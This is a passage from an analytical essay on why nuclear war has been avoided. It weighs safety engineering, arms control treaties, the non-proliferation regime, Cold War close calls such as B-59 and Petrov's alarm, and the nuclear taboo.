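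Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear operations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He regarded these operations as a hard case for Perrow's theory because the nuclear forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or started a war by accident. Yet he found a long series of dangerous incidents in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service and improvised a way around the safeguard that required two separate control centres for a launch.

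Sagan's account of Thule shows how a backup can create a new danger. The Air Force had a large radar station there to detect Soviet missiles, and it kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling nearby so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed. If the bomber had crashed into the station, the radar and the crew might have gone silent together, just as they would in a Soviet attack. In January 1968, a B-52 on this duty crashed about seven miles from the runway.

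Sagan also found that commands failed to learn from embarrassing incidents because they played them down and blamed individual operators. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. La Porte replied in 1994 that the Berkeley group had described how a few organisations managed to be safe and had never claimed that others would be. Incidents that stopped short of disaster are also hard to interpret, because they may show that the system was dangerous or that its safeguards worked.

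Stevens's history, published after Sagan's book, contains evidence for both sides. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs behave more safely in such an accident, but the Air Force had not yet fitted it. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that such fixes reached the weapons on time. The first weapon with the new safety hardware, the B61-5 bomb, also had a safety problem. The ageing fighters that carried it in Europe could not send the coded signal in flight. Ground crews could have sent it before take-off, but the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when loading the bombs, which left them on peacetime alert without one of their two main protections against accidental explosion.

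Sandia's managers also had trouble accepting criticism. In the 1960s one of its engineers, Tom Brumleve, complained in a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more staff worked on the weapons' reliability than on their safety. Managers recalled the copies and kept only one on file. But they also discussed Brumleve's concerns, invited him to what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety, and reorganised the work. Designers found some faults before any accident exposed them. In 1962 they discovered that radio and radar signals might trigger a safety component in one type of bomb, and the military took the bombs off duty until engineers had replaced the component.

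Perrow's warning also applies to the arithmetic behind Walske's limits. Suppose two safety devices each fail once in 1,000 accidents, but in one of every 100 cases where the first fails, the same cause also defeats the second. The chance that both fail is then about 1 in 91,000, which is eleven times the limit. Sandia uses two different mechanisms to avoid such shared failures, though Plummer and Greenwood admit that lack of space sometimes prevents designers from making the devices fully independent. The strong-link design does answer part of Perrow's objection by making safety depend on fewer parts, so engineers no longer have to predict every way a crash might unfold.

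This evidence suggests that domestic safeguards prevented some nuclear explosions that could otherwise have happened, most clearly in the crashes where a weapon's conventional explosives went off. It also suggests that the safeguards were less reliable than the people in charge believed.

### Agreements between rivals

The "hotline", a teleprinter link that carried written messages directly between Washington and Moscow, opened in August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send and translate, and Khrushchev had broadcast his final decision on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help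 the ship, not to join the war.

Two days later the Soviet premier used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. A fast channel can carry threats as easily as reassurance, and it does not necessarily correct either side's mistaken beliefs about the other. The hotline was working throughout the early 1980s, when Andropov suspected an American attack and American analysts failed to see how worried Soviet leaders were.

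Other agreements deal with particular ways a war might start by mistake. In a 1971 agreement, the two superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion. In 1972, after years of their warships harassing and sometimes colliding with each other, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and has the two navies meet every year to review complaints. Since 1988 each side has promised to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that the other does not mistake a test for an attack.

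The case that the 1963 test ban prevented war is weaker. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But they kept testing underground and developing new weapons.

Treaties that limit nuclear arsenals work mainly by making each side's forces predictable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) says that, at their best, they help the parties avoid dangerous and costly build-ups. These treaties require verification, because a government that suspects cheating will plan for the worst. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, let inspectors visit missile and bomber bases. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, choose a missile and count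 the warheads on it. It allowed 18 such visits a year and required a data exchange every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*.

These inspections came too late to explain how the world survived the Cold War. Earlier arms control had slowed the build-up without reversing it, and according to Asterisk, the two superpowers still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. If agreements helped to prevent nuclear war in those years, the hotline and the rules on ships and missile tests are more likely to have helped than the limits on arsenals.

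### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and defenders of the treaties often credit the treaties for the difference. Asterisk traces the warning to a secret study that McNamara had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara expected eight more countries to have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others might follow as the cost fell by 50 to 80 percent.

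Four countries already had nuclear weapons, so McNamara's list implied twelve by 1973, but the actual number was six. Half the countries on his list (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually built the bomb, and the other four never did. Kennedy's higher figure depended on a guess about what cheaper weapons would lead to. Some of the gap may only show that the forecast was too high.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear states to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, under a system known as safeguards.

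Asterisk compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear exports, but inspectors could still visit only sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more access, but it binds only the 140 or so states that have accepted it.

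An essay published by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, argues that other causes did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes because the United States offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to cut off military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Sweden and Switzerland decided that the bomb would cost too much. Argentina and Brazil changed course when they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled its six weapons as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb, and the treaty did not stop them.

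Timing supports much of this argument, because several states did not end their weapons programmes in response to joining the treaty. Taiwan ratified it in 1970 and South Korea in 1975, but both continued weapons work until Washington forced them to give it up. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined only after abandoning their programmes.

But the rival explanations are also incomplete. Iraq kept trying to build a weapon after its reactor was bombed, and UN inspectors dismantled the programme after 1991. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, which gave each some assurance that the other's change of policy was real. American pressure on allies was also easier to apply when Washington could point to a promise that nearly every country had made. According to Asterisk, inspections and the threat of sanctions discouraged countries from building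 a bomb, while alliances reduced their need for one. The treaty was probably a contributing cause that mattered most to undecided governments and made little difference to those that had made up their minds.

Whether this also made nuclear war less likely depends on whether more nuclear states would have raised the risk. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each extra state brings its own chances of accident, theft and misjudgement. Waltz nevertheless thought that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer, because new owners would become cautious too. Sagan replied that they would also have to run nuclear organisations, often with less money and weaker civilian control than the United States. Locks and guards also protect weapons much less well when the government in charge of them is collapsing. *The Conundrum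 of Close Calls*, by Pauly and Sagan, describes cases in which political instability put nuclear test sites, weapons in transit and even deployed weapons at risk.

### The treaties in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now caps strategic nuclear weapons, for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). In September 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. President Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and American officials said it should cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks at this stage. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States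 did.

Verification had broken down well before the caps expired. Inspectors stopped travelling in 2020 because of the pandemic and never went back. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though its foreign ministry said, according to BusinessDay, that the country had kept to the numerical limits until the treaty ended. Each side can still watch the other's missile bases by satellite but cannot count the warheads inside a missile that way. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, told the Senate in February that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both sides began to expand their arsenals.

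The NPT is still in force, with 191 member states, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026 and spent four weeks negotiating a text that was eight pages long by the end. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference president had already dropped language on no first use and on a successor to New START. The final dispute was over Iran. The American delegate accused Iran of denying access to inspectors and holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country twice in less than eight months.

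The failure leaves every member's legal obligations in place, and the next conference is due in 2031. The fighting over Iran is a new test of the alternative approach, stopping proliferation by force. Perry World House judged in 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not yet succeeded. It also doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can be adapted to three, now that China is becoming a nuclear peer of the United States and Russia. Some older agreements have lasted better than the limits on weapons. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of its missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

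## The case for luck, from the record of close calls

Locks and two-person rules are of limited help when someone has a working weapon, a plausible warning of attack and a few minutes to decide. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list thirteen events between 1962 and 2002 in which they think someone came close to using a nuclear weapon. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented nuclear use more than once, often by disobeying instructions.

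Weiner (2023) describes the more common view of close calls, that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that things go wrong but calmer judgment prevails, technical safeguards work and leaders choose not to launch.

### What counts as luck

The main academic proponent of the luck explanation is the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who also worked on the Chatham House study. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he treats an outcome as lucky if the controls in place did not secure it. In Kalanyos's *What Luck Has to Do With It* (2025), this happens when an incident gets past the safeguards that should have prevented it, then does not escalate because of something the planners had not accounted for.

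To apply the definition to a case, we identify what stopped the event from leading to war and ask whether anyone had arranged for it to be there. This test doesn't measure how close the event came to war. An escape can be lucky even when disaster was unlikely, as when a driver falls asleep on an empty road and wakes up unhurt.

Kalanyos also separates luck from chance. In his account of brinkmanship, Schelling assumes that leaders know roughly how much danger they are creating. Pelopidas objects that the people managing a crisis don't know about some of its dangers, so they cannot raise or lower them on purpose. In October 1962, for example, the American sailors hunting Soviet submarines near Cuba did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Schelling described colleagues who were troubled by the crisis as "a bunch of nervous nellies". According to Katzenstein, he told the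 film director Stanley Kubrick soon afterwards that he could think of no plausible path to nuclear war.

Several officials have said that luck helped prevent nuclear war. Kalanyos lists Dean Acheson, Kennedy's envoy to France during the Cuban missile crisis; the last commander of the US Strategic Air Command; and the KGB officer responsible for Cuba. McNamara denied for years that luck had played a part in the crisis, then changed his mind. Their testimony deserves some weight because officials seldom gain by admitting that they were not in control.

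### Cuba, October 1962

On 1 October 1962 the Soviet navy sent four submarines towards Cuba with nuclear torpedoes of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. One of the captains recalled that their orders let them fire these torpedoes without asking Moscow if depth charges ruptured the hull or if they came under fire on the surface. American warships were dropping practice charges to make submarines surface. Washington had told Moscow it would do this, but nobody passed the message on to the submarines.

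On 27 October, one of the submarines, B-59, was under these charges and out of contact with the General Staff. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started. "We will die, but we will sink them all," he said, according to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board. On B-59 a nuclear launch needed the consent of three senior officers. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders, and the submarine surfaced.

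Orlov's recollections appeared in print only in 2002, and it is hard to tell from them whether Savitsky meant to fire. Another captain in the group, Nikolai Shumkov of B-130, also had torpedoes readied, but Lewis and colleagues report that he did so mainly because he feared the political officer would denounce him for hesitating. Savitsky may also have been acting for the sake of appearances. If B-59 had fired, the torpedo would have struck American warships, not American soil, and Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. The submarine was therefore much closer to using a nuclear weapon than to starting an all-out nuclear war.

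The same day, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect fallout from a Soviet test. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over the Chukotka Peninsula in the Soviet Far East. An unknown voice on the radio told him to turn further right, which would have taken him deeper into Soviet territory. He grew suspicious, asked for a code and got no reply. When he picked up Russian music, he realised where he was and headed for Alaska. Soviet MiG fighters chased him for 300 miles, until they had to turn back for fuel.

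The Americans sent two F-102 fighters to find Maultsby and escort him home. Because forces in Alaska were on alert, the fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot flew alone and could fire by pressing a few buttons. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided clear of Soviet airspace. McNamara did not learn that a U-2 was missing until more than an hour and a half after it had crossed the Soviet border, and another U-2 had permission to fly the same route. Khrushchev later suggested to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the intruder for a nuclear bomber.

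No procedure kept the MiGs and the F-102s apart. If they had met, the remaining barrier to using a nuclear weapon would have been the self-control of an outnumbered pilot far from any superior. By Pelopidas's definition, this is the clearest instance of luck in the Cuban crisis, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for the B-59 incident.

A less well-supported story comes from the American missile bases on Okinawa, in Japan. IPS's *Nuclear 'Close-Calls' Prove Deterrence No Guarantee for Peace* (2026) reports that Chie Sunada, of the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, told the story at an event alongside this year's NPT review conference. In her account, crews received what looked like authentic launch orders during the crisis. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on site, noticed that the orders did not match the missiles' level of readiness, and that the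 missiles were aimed mainly at China, which was not involved. He told the crews to stand down. If this happened, it was closer to a launch than anything else in the record, because the order had reached the people who could carry it out. But other veterans dispute the account, so it is weak evidence.

The leaders were also trying to prevent an accidental war. Katzenstein argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev came to treat accidental war as a common enemy. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to disperse Britain's nuclear bombers because he had observed that mobilisation sometimes causes war. Yet veterans of the bomber force all recall that crews sat in their cockpits for some hours that afternoon, at five minutes' readiness instead of the usual fifteen, and it is still unclear why.

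In November 1962, a false warning reached two people who handled it in opposite ways. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer, had been spying for Britain and the United States. His code for an imminent Soviet attack was two phone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The Soviets had arrested him in October. When the calls came, Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed that Penkovsky had been caught and the code broken. He did not tell London, although he was supposed to.

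Penkovsky's CIA handler got the same signal and did report it. His superiors checked further, and as a result the Soviets caught and expelled an American diplomat. Cowell's silence therefore looks less decisive than if only he had received the calls. People higher up could also doubt the warning.

### False alarms from computers and radar

On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers. Staff checked the warning against the early-warning radars, which showed no attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter: "What kind of mechanism is it which allows a possibility of such incidents?" In 1980 NORAD changed its rules on the evidence needed to support a launch on warning.

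Less than seven months after the first false alarm, a faulty computer chip caused another. Lewis and colleagues recount that at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he heard in a third call that no other warning system had detected any missiles.

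These alarms are poor evidence for luck as Pelopidas defines it. NORAD had more than one kind of sensor so that staff could check one against another, and both times they did. Even if Brzezinski had called Carter a minute earlier, the president would still have had to order a launch, and the correction was already on its way. The alarms do show that commanders had very little time to correct a mistake, and that fixing one fault did not prevent another from producing the same kind of warning.

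The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is more famous and harder to assess. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Soviet early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Readings from other satellites matched the warning, and the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even and reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight had reflected onto the satellites' sensors.

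A later Chatham House case study, which relies mainly on Petrov's own interviews, describes why he distrusted the warning. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. No radar or telescope data confirmed the satellite warning. He was an engineer and had spent several weeks debugging the system's main computer. The warning's high reliability rating also made him suspicious, because he did not think the system could give that rating in that night's conditions.

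Writers disagree about what Petrov did and what he had the power to do. Compact's *America Is Sleepwalking Into Nuclear War* says he refused to order a retaliatory strike, but he had no authority to order one. Nautilus and the Claremont Review of Books say he did not tell his superiors, whereas Chatham House says he told them the alarm was false. His superiors at the warning system's headquarters reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted Andropov about retaliating. The satellite warnings may also have gone to the General Staff automatically, in which case Petrov was advising people who could already see the alarm.

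Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had said that the attack was real. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Nautilus quotes him calling it "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". Petrov found out that he was right only after another 15 to 20 minutes, while Soviet leaders would have had about eight to 15 minutes for any checks.

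But there are reasons to think others would have doubted the warning too. Chatham House believes Soviet policy was to launch under attack, not on a warning alone. Twelve of the satellites had already failed. A Soviet general who had worked on nuclear command said such alarms were frequent because the technology was unreliable. Officers who have seen many false alarms are slower to believe the next one, although more alarms also mean more chances for someone to believe one.

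On 25 January 1995 a false alarm got further up the chain of command than Petrov's had. Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews. According to Compact, aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the "suitcase", the device for authorising a nuclear strike. Yeltsin waited, and further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

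Only one person's decision then stood between the alarm and an order to launch. But the danger may have been smaller than in 1983, because Russia was on good terms with the West and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack. The number of steps left before a launch is therefore a poor measure of risk unless we also know how much the people taking them feared an attack.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, and was more realistic than usual. It followed an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Headquarters staff moved to their wartime command posts, and crews loaded aircraft with convincing dummy bombs. Soviet intelligence officers had orders to watch for such signs. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane,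 feared that Moscow would misread the exercise, and Reagan, who had been due to take part, did not.

During the exercise, Soviet forces loaded real nuclear bombs onto aircraft in Eastern Europe, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). American commanders would usually have answered with a similar move, to show that they were watching and ready. When Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, reported the Soviet activity, his commander, Billy Minter, was about to respond that way. Slate reports that Perroots advised him to hold off because the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise. Minter took the advice, and the exercise ended without further trouble.

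The presidential board that reviewed the episode in 1990 concluded that Perroots "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance", in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books. The board called his decision fortuitous. Usual practice would have led to a counter-alert, so if a counter-alert would have been dangerous, the episode fits Pelopidas's definition of luck well.

Historians still disagree about whether the danger was real. Sceptics note that the known records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, do not mention Able Archer. Several senior Soviet figures later denied knowing of any preparations to strike first. Those who think the danger was real reply that some of the records are still secret, and that Andropov was in hospital, where bedside conversations would have left few traces. According to American intelligence released in 2021, a Soviet air commander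 in Eastern Europe ordered all his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

The evidence supports a real military alert, but not the claim that leaders in Moscow expected an attack that week or meant to launch one. The greater danger may have come from officers further down the chain of command, who had armed aircraft and were watching the other side for signs of war. Some may have been physically able to use their weapons without Moscow's permission.

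### How far each event was from a launch

| Event | What went wrong | What still had to happen before a nuclear launch | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, October 1962 | The crew took practice charges for an attack | Three officers had to agree, and the crew had to fire | Arkhipov's judgement, backed by the rule on consent |
| U-2 over Chukotka, October 1962 | A lost spy plane drew fighters from both sides, two of them with nuclear missiles | One American pilot had to fire, or Soviet leaders had to treat the flight as an attack | No planned barrier; the fighters did not meet and Khrushchev was cautious |
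| Okinawa, October 1962 (disputed) | Crews reportedly received a mistaken launch order | The crews had to obey | Reportedly, Bassett's judgement |
| Penkovsky's signal, November 1962 | A spy's code falsely warned of a Soviet attack | Intelligence chiefs had to believe it, and a leader had to order a launch | Cowell's judgement; further checks after the CIA handler's report |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Exercise data looked like a real attack | Commanders had to confirm the warning, and the president had to order a launch | A cross-check with radar |
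| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty chip produced a false warning | Carter had to hear of it and order a launch | A cross-check with other sensors |
| Petrov, September 1983 | Satellites registered sunlight as missiles | Headquarters, the General Staff and Andropov had to accept the warning, and Andropov had to order a launch | Petrov's judgement, with no radar evidence to support the alarm |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Soviet air units armed for nuclear war during a NATO exercise | Tension had to rise further, and then Moscow or a field commander had to act | Perroots's judgement and Minter's restraint |
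| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Notice of a research launch did not reach radar crews | Yeltsin had to order a launch | Yeltsin's caution and further tracking |

### Whether these events were close

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviewed 25 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Lewis and colleagues. Tertrais argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful. He also argues that the incidents ranged from not so close to very distant, and that luck does not explain why they ended well. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

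Part of the disagreement is about facts. The most alarming version of each disputed case relies heavily on one witness: Orlov for B-59, Petrov for the satellite alarm, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, for Soviet fears during Able Archer. There is other evidence for the Soviet military alert during Able Archer. All three men may have been honest, but their accounts are hard to check. New documents could show whether Savitsky gave an order to prepare the torpedo, whether the General Staff saw the satellite warning, and what Andropov thought in November 1983.

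Even with complete records, people would disagree about what counts as "close". Lewis and colleagues include events in which leaders or officers considered using nuclear weapons and, in the researchers' view, nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They include the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. An Israeli official later recalled that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise the first steps towards a nuclear "demonstration". Meir refused, and one of her advisers, worried that Dayan might not pass on her refusal, urged her to call the head of the nuclear agency herself.

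Calling this a near-use of nuclear weapons overstates what happened. A minister made a proposal, and the person with the authority to reject it did so. Counting every refusal as a close call treats a leader's caution as evidence of danger, when Tertrais would reasonably take it as evidence of safety.

Counting the remaining steps can also understate the danger. At least three more levels of command had to accept Petrov's alarm before any launch, but they would all have relied on the same satellites and worked under the same time pressure, after two years of hearing that an American surprise attack was possible. Barriers with so much in common may fail together, which was also Perrow's objection to backup devices.

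The answer also depends on what the event might have led to. In October 1962, an officer on B-59 or an F-102 pilot over the Bering Strait could have used a nuclear weapon without any decision in Washington or Moscow. The result might have been one explosion at sea or in the air, after which the two leaders could still have prevented a wider war. A launch in response to the computer alarms would have required mistakes by many more people, but it would have been an all-out attack.

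Tertrais has the stronger argument on the two NORAD alarms, where the planned checks worked, and probably on the Norwegian rocket. The events of 27 October 1962 support Pelopidas, because frightened men whom their governments could not reach had nuclear weapons. The Petrov and Able Archer cases remain unresolved, because both depend on how people would have reacted to a report or an alert that never came.

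Nobody has a full list of close calls. Andrew Bennett warns that secrecy makes the known cases a biased sample, and presumes the real number is higher. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea. But surviving documents can make an event look more dramatic than it was. When East Germany's security service shredded its files in 1989, it kept those that portrayed its agents as skilful or as peacemakers.

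### Whether human judgement is part of the system

Tertrais's case is stronger if the people who kept these events from escalating count as safeguards. Armed forces put officers in front of warning screens because they know that machines make mistakes. Assessing warnings was Petrov's job. The Soviet navy required three officers to agree before B-59 could use its nuclear torpedo, and one of them disagreed. On this view, the events ended safely because the safeguards worked as intended, not because of luck.

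The reply holds when an institution chose a person for their judgement, trained them to use it and gave them the authority to act on it. NORAD's staff come close to that standard, but Petrov meets it only in part. He was covering for a sick colleague that night, and Chatham House thinks his scientific background made him question the data more than some of his colleagues would have. Blair, who knew him slightly, believed nobody had conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final.

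The consent rule on B-59 is also a mixed case. On the other three submarines, only the captain and the political officer had to agree to a launch, so Arkhipov's objection might not have counted if he had been aboard one of them. But Orlov recalled that B-59's political officer also helped to calm Savitsky, so requiring only those two officers' consent might still have prevented a launch there.

The cases of Cowell and Perroots fit the reply worst. Cowell withheld a warning he was supposed to send, and Perroots advised against the normal response. Both were right. But when an institution is saved because its staff depart from its rules, nobody knows how often they will do so or whether they will choose the right occasions.

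Human judgement also failed in those years. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a South Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet air defence controllers mistook it for an American reconnaissance plane. The fighter pilot behind it reported flashing lights, which might have made the controllers reconsider, but they ordered him to fire. All 269 people on board died. The pilot later said he could tell it was a Boeing but had clear orders. The stakes in a decision to launch nuclear missiles would have been far higher, and people might have been more cautious. Still, the controllers belonged to the same armed service as Petrov and were under the same political strain, and they acted on a false identification.

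At the 2026 event on close calls, Yanliang Pan, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, pointed out that people contribute to failures as well as rescues. Discussing automated warning systems and the NORAD alarms, he noted that these close calls had occurred while humans were in control, IPS reports. Pan thinks that people should keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that their presence does not remove the risks of automation. An automated warning can make an operator too trusting and leave too little time to think, so the useful question is how automation changes the reliability of human control.

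## The case for shared beliefs about nuclear danger

When Petrov and Yeltsin doubted the warnings they received, both knew that acting on a false one could lead to nuclear war. People who credit shared beliefs with preventing such a war think this kind of knowledge restrained leaders on both sides throughout the Cold War. Their case draws on several beliefs, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

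### Seeing the result in advance

The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball. He argues that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders who went to war in August 1914 had foreseen the Europe of 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires destroyed. Leaders in the nuclear age can easily picture how a nuclear war would end. In a 2014 BusinessDay column, Nye wrote that this "crystal-ball effect" strongly influenced American and Soviet leaders during the Cuban missile crisis.

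The United States and the Soviet Union separately came to believe that a nuclear war would be disastrous. Their physicists did not have to trust each other to agree about blast and fallout. In March 1954, the month of the most powerful American hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Within weeks Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and several colleagues drafted an article warning that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Malenkov's rivals forced him to retract his statement, and the official line was again that only capitalism would perish. But in 1956 Khrushchev, who had been one of those rivals, told the Communist Party that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable.

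Nye's best evidence from 1962 could be explained by either foresight or deterrence. Interviews at Harvard with participants in the Cuban missile crisis showed that even the slightest prospect of nuclear war had deterred Kennedy, despite massive American superiority. The retaliation threshold also predicts that he would be deterred despite that superiority.

The comparison with 1914 also has a weakness, which is that knowing a war would be disastrous may not be enough to prevent it. Graham Allison, in *2014*, an essay on the risk of war between the United States and China, agrees that none of Europe's leaders would have made the same choices again, but he calls leaders' knowledge that a war would be folly "relevant but not dispositive". Some people in 1914 did foresee the damage. In late July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, warned his government that the coming war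 would wreck the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. He pressed for mobilisation anyway, because he thought war was unavoidable and that Germany would lose by waiting.

### A taboo that its opponents complained about

In his Nobel lecture, Schelling treats the nuclear taboo as a convention, which people keep partly because they expect everyone else to keep it. The taboo therefore depends on what each side thinks the other believes.

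Some of the best evidence for the taboo comes from an official who wanted to get rid of it. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, President Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said that the country must somehow "remove the taboo". A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document under which nuclear weapons would be "as available for use as other munitions". Schelling doubted that such declarations changed much, since people do not abandon a taboo just because someone declares it gone. In September 1964 President Johnson said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that no nation had used one in "19 peril-filled years". Schelling took this to mean that the years of restraint had become an investment that a president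 would be reluctant to throw away.

The aversion extended to explosions that had nothing to do with war. In the 1970s someone proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling recalled that American arms controllers and energy analysts all dismissed the idea without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill people with little damage to buildings, did give a reason, which rested on a belief about how likely a small nuclear war is to grow. They feared that commanders would be tempted to use the bomb and that larger weapons would follow.

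Schelling thought the Soviet Union had accepted the distinction between nuclear and conventional war while officially denying it. Throughout the 1960s Moscow said that any war in Europe would be nuclear. Yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war. NATO was also building up its conventional forces. Schelling called both buildups unacknowledged arms control, because each side was paying for the ability to fight without nuclear weapons.

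Tannenwald defines the taboo as the belief that nuclear use is wrong, not the record of non-use, so the record alone cannot prove that the taboo exists. She considers the objection that morality may add nothing, because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and no defence against them works, which makes a convention against using them plainly rational. She replies that the norm grew even though the United States, the country with the most power to shape it, officially resisted it for a long time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* lists the groups she credits with building the norm, including grassroots anti-nuclear movements, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations.

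### Wars against opponents who could not retaliate

Schelling conceded that fear of retaliation explains the superpowers' restraint towards each other. His evidence for the taboo includes the wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, as well as Israel's war with Egypt in 1973 and Britain's war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

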